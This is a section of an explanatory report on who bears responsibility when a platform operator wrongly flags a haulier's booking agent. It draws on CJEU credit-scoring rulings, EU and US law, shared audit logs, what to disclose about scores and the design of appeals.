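| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | Its warehouse had packed only half of each order | Record the shortage when the haulier collected the goods |
| Hospital group | Half the boxes were missing, but not where they went missing | Report the shortage without blaming the carrier |
| Operator | All four bad reports involved the same wholesaler | Look for a common cause before issuing a warning |
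| Care homes, which also use the haulier | Their own deliveries had always arrived in full | Give their own records some weight |
| Haulier | It had delivered everything it collected | Contest the reports, if it had known about them |

Reid and colleagues observe that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. That is partly true here, but the wholesaler and the operator could have prevented the mistake more easily than the other parties. The wholesaler set it off by marking half-filled orders complete. The operator had the records of all 20 jobs, so it could have seen that the only bad reports concerned one wholesaler's goods, and checking those reports would have taken a few minutes. If responsibility falls on whoever could most easily have prevented the loss, most of it belongs to these two.

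### When producing a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced a similar dispute over credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it treated as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

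Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, and the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It also found the effect significant, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

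The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman couldn't demand a full explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made the decision. The bank might owe her an explanation, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when others rely heavily on it. The GDPR prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The Court left it to a German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. It did not decide how a scorer and a lender should share the cost of a wrong score.

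The ruling makes a scorer's duties depend partly on how customers use its scores, so the scorer needs to know what they do with them. If nearly all of them refuse anyone with a low score, the scorer can't claim that it only informed them. If they treat the score as one consideration among several, the scorer's duties are less clear, and the Court gave no percentage that would settle the question.

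Having a person approve each refusal may not change much. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that even if people took part in the banks' decisions, they followed SCHUFA's scores in almost all of them. Tired reviewers rarely stop a dangerous command, so their approval would also be weak evidence that anyone had reconsidered a score.

### What a scorer has to explain

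A second case dealt with the explanation itself. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, rated her a poor risk. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good, according to the full judgment on the legal database BAILII. Dun & Bradstreet said only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

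An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and the value it had given the customer for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check the company's account. The CJEU put more emphasis on whether the customer could understand the explanation. It held that neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The scorer has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which data it used and how. One way to do this is to say how different data would have changed the result.

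A scorer that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

By this standard, telling the haulier that its score is (16 + 1)/(20 + 2) would explain very little. A useful explanation would include which four deliveries lowered the score and the fact that the operator had counted their missing boxes against the haulier.

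### Many rights for people, few for companies

The haulier can't rely on either judgment, because the GDPR protects people and the haulier is a company. A self-employed driver whose booking agent lost all its work probably could, since the agent's delivery record would also be the driver's own. An employee responsible for an agent might also have rights under the GDPR if her employer used the agent's score to judge her work.

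Other laws cover different kinds of restriction, but none clearly fits the haulier's case.

| Law | Whom it protects | What it provides | Would it help the haulier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | People | An explanation and a way to contest certain automated decisions | Only if the haulier were a self-employed person |
| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | Businesses that sell to consumers through a platform | Reasons for a suspension and a complaints system | No, because the network connects businesses with one another |
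| EU Digital Services Act | People and companies that use hosting services | Reasons for restrictions and, on larger online platforms, a complaints system | Probably not |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Individual consumers | A right to dispute errors in credit reports | No |
| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | People affected by certain AI systems | Human oversight and records of the system's operation | No, though they might help its drivers |

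The Platform-to-Business Regulation comes closest to what a suspended agent's owner needs. A platform that suspends a seller must give the specific facts behind its decision, including the content of other people's complaints. But the regulation may be repealed. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June, included the repeal in a wider simplification of EU digital law.

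On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced an agreed position on that simplification (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would next negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions. The same package could amend the GDPR. The European Commission had proposed changing Article 22, but the digital rights organisation EDRi found that an early Council draft appeared to drop the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). For now, both the regulation and Article 22 remain in force.

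Under the Digital Services Act, a company must give reasons when it restricts a user because of content the user provided, such as an illegal listing. A warning about late or incomplete deliveries probably falls outside that duty. Where the Act's complaints system applies, users have at least six months to complain, and qualified staff must supervise decisions on those complaints.

US credit law offers a useful model, though it doesn't cover companies' scores. It divides responsibility among the same three parties as in the haulier's case. A lender that refuses credit because of a report must name the credit bureau and tell the consumer how to dispute errors. The bureau must investigate a dispute free of charge, normally within 30 days, and remove information it can't verify. The company that supplied the information must also check it. Hood proposes a market for agent scores modelled on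 credit bureaus, and expects the bureaus' procedures for disputes and corrections to carry over to agents.

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply only to listed uses, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules don't cover a score that measures only whether a company's booking agent completes jobs, but they could cover a system that rated the haulier's drivers and assigned their work. If they did, the company using that system would have to assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

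Those duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore introduce a driver-rating system in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties until it significantly changed the design.

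The haulier's best protection would be its contract with the platform. The four companies could agree from the start that the operator must give reasons for a warning, show the evidence and hear appeals. Otherwise, the haulier might have to sue after the damage is done, as MeetingTV did over its blocked web domains.

### Tracing a mistake across companies

An appeal doesn't help much if nobody can find out what happened. Each company in the network keeps its own log, and no single log shows where the boxes went missing. The companies can join their logs by giving each order a number that stays with it from purchase to delivery. The table shows the joined record for one disputed order.

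| Event | Who signs the record | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Order placed | Hospital group | 400 |
| Order marked complete | Wholesaler | 400 |
| Goods collected | Wholesaler and haulier | 200 |
| Goods delivered | Haulier and hospital group | 200 |

The shortage clearly happened before the haulier collected the goods. The collection record is convincing because the two companies that signed it had opposing interests. The wholesaler wouldn't want to admit packing too few boxes, and the haulier wouldn't want to sign for boxes it hadn't received.

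Combined records can also reveal prices and customers to competitors. Each company could keep its own log and release only the entries for a disputed order. It could also give the operator a digital fingerprint of each new entry, so that later changes can be detected.

The operator must also be able to reproduce the score. Suppose it changes its formula a month after the warning to count the latest 50 jobs instead of 20. If 46 of the haulier's latest 50 jobs were good when it was warned, the new formula gives 47/52, or 0.90. A reviewer who used the new formula would not see why the haulier was warned. The operator must therefore record the formula version, the threshold and the exact reports used for each score. The signed scores in Hood's draft include only some of this information.

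Every important choice needs a named person responsible for it. Microsoft's specification requires a human sponsor for each agent, but the booking agent's sponsor had no control over the operator's threshold. A platform should also record who approved the formula, who set the threshold and who can lift a warning. Otherwise, the haulier could spend days finding someone with the authority to correct the mistake.

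### One scorer to sue or fifty buyers

Suppose the haulier loses $2,000 in profit each day, spread equally over its 50 customers. After ten days it has lost $20,000. If one central warning caused all the refusals, the haulier has one body to complain to and a claim that may be worth pursuing. A regulator can also inspect one scorer much more easily than 50.

If the customers had each judged the haulier for themselves, each refusal would have cost it only $400. Suing any one customer would rarely be worthwhile, and a company is normally free to choose its carriers without giving reasons. Customers who judge separately are less likely to all make the same mistake, so the haulier would need a remedy less often. But if they all made the same mistake, perhaps because they used the same model, the haulier might have no remedy.

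A central scorer is easier to find but may be no easier to challenge, because it controls the formula and much of the evidence, and the haulier may depend on its platform for work. The operator could also use that power to exclude its own liability in its terms, which companies with nowhere else to trade might have to accept.

Liability would give the operator a reason to be more careful. In the earlier network of 100,000 agents, 999 of the 1,094 flags were wrong. If each wrong flag cost a company $20,000, a $30 check on every flag that prevented half of the wrong ones would save companies an average of about $9,100 per flag. But the operator would gain none of that unless it bore some of the loss.

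Too much liability can also do harm. An operator that pays for every wrong warning but not for the harm it fails to prevent will issue too few warnings. Buyers that could be sued for an honest report will stop reporting. US credit law reduces this risk by limiting some claims against companies that supply information without malice.

The four companies could instead divide responsibility by who made each choice. The hospital group would answer for careless or knowingly false reports, and the operator for how it combined reports into a score. Each customer would answer for ignoring strong evidence of its own. If the operator ordered a block that no customer could refuse, it alone would answer for the block.

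### What to publish and what to withhold

Owners can contest a score more easily if they know how the operator calculated it. Published criteria also let them fix problems before they lose work, and let outsiders check that the operator treats everyone alike. The objection is that a dishonest seller can use the same information to cheat as much as possible without being caught.

How much secrecy helps depends on what the operator hides. If a seller knows that the operator uses its latest 20 orders and a threshold of 0.80, it can deliberately fail three of every 20 and still score 18/22, or 0.82. If the seller knows only that the threshold is between 0.75 and 0.85, it must stop at two to be safe. Hiding the exact threshold therefore prevents one failed order in 20, but it also leaves honest sellers unsure how close they are to a warning.

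Secrecy matters more when the operator is looking for hijacked agents, because an attacker who learns exactly which request triggered an alert can avoid that request next time. The agent's owner still needs to know that the operator suspects a hijacking, but a reviewer may have to examine the details in private.

Existing laws require partial disclosure. The Platform-to-Business Regulation requires platforms to publish the main factors that determine sellers' rankings, but not their algorithms or information that would let sellers manipulate search results. US consumers who receive their credit scores also learn the main factors that lowered them, usually no more than four, but not the formula.

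Even a good explanation can reveal roughly where a secret threshold lies. If the operator told the haulier that one fewer bad report would have prevented the warning, the haulier could place the threshold between 0.77 and 0.82. If the operator said only that the four disputed reports had made the difference, the haulier would still know which reports to contest, but could narrow the threshold only to between 0.77 and 0.95.

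### An appeal that takes days

US law allows 30 days for a credit dispute, and a delay that long would cost the haulier $60,000. An appeal on an agent platform has to move faster, and much of the evidence is already digital.

The operator could send the haulier a notice with the warning, listing the four deliveries, the companies that reported them and the person handling the case. The haulier would reply with its signed collection records. The hospital group would then have two working days to support its reports or withdraw them. The operator would leave out any report that nobody could verify. Meanwhile, customers could keep giving the haulier small jobs, unless the operator suspected a hijacking or another serious danger.

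Dishonest sellers might dispute every bad report, hoping that busy buyers won't respond. Signed delivery records reduce this risk because the buyer has already supplied its evidence. The operator could also charge a small fee for repeated appeals that fail, but a fee for the first appeal would discourage small companies with a good case.

If the haulier and the operator still disagreed, the case would go to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision. The reviewer would see the threshold and any other secret information, much as a regulator or court would under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The haulier would see the evidence and the reasons for the outcome. The reviewer would need the power to correct the score, because the operator could ignore a recommendation and leave the score unchanged.

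If the haulier's appeal succeeds, the operator should also send the corrected score and an explanation to each of the 50 customers that acted on the warning, since some might otherwise keep the haulier on their own blocklists. The operator could compensate the haulier for lost work using a fund that all the companies pay into, then recover the money from whoever caused the mistake.

Even accurate records of past failures can keep an agent out of work long after its owner has fixed the cause. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) describes a ruling on people who had obtained a discharge from their debts. Germany's public insolvency register kept a record of the discharge for six months, while credit agencies kept it for three years. The Court held that the agencies could not keep it longer than the register, because a discharge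 should let people return to economic life. An agent platform could likewise stop counting old failures after a fixed period, if the owner couldn't erase them sooner by registering the agent under a new name.
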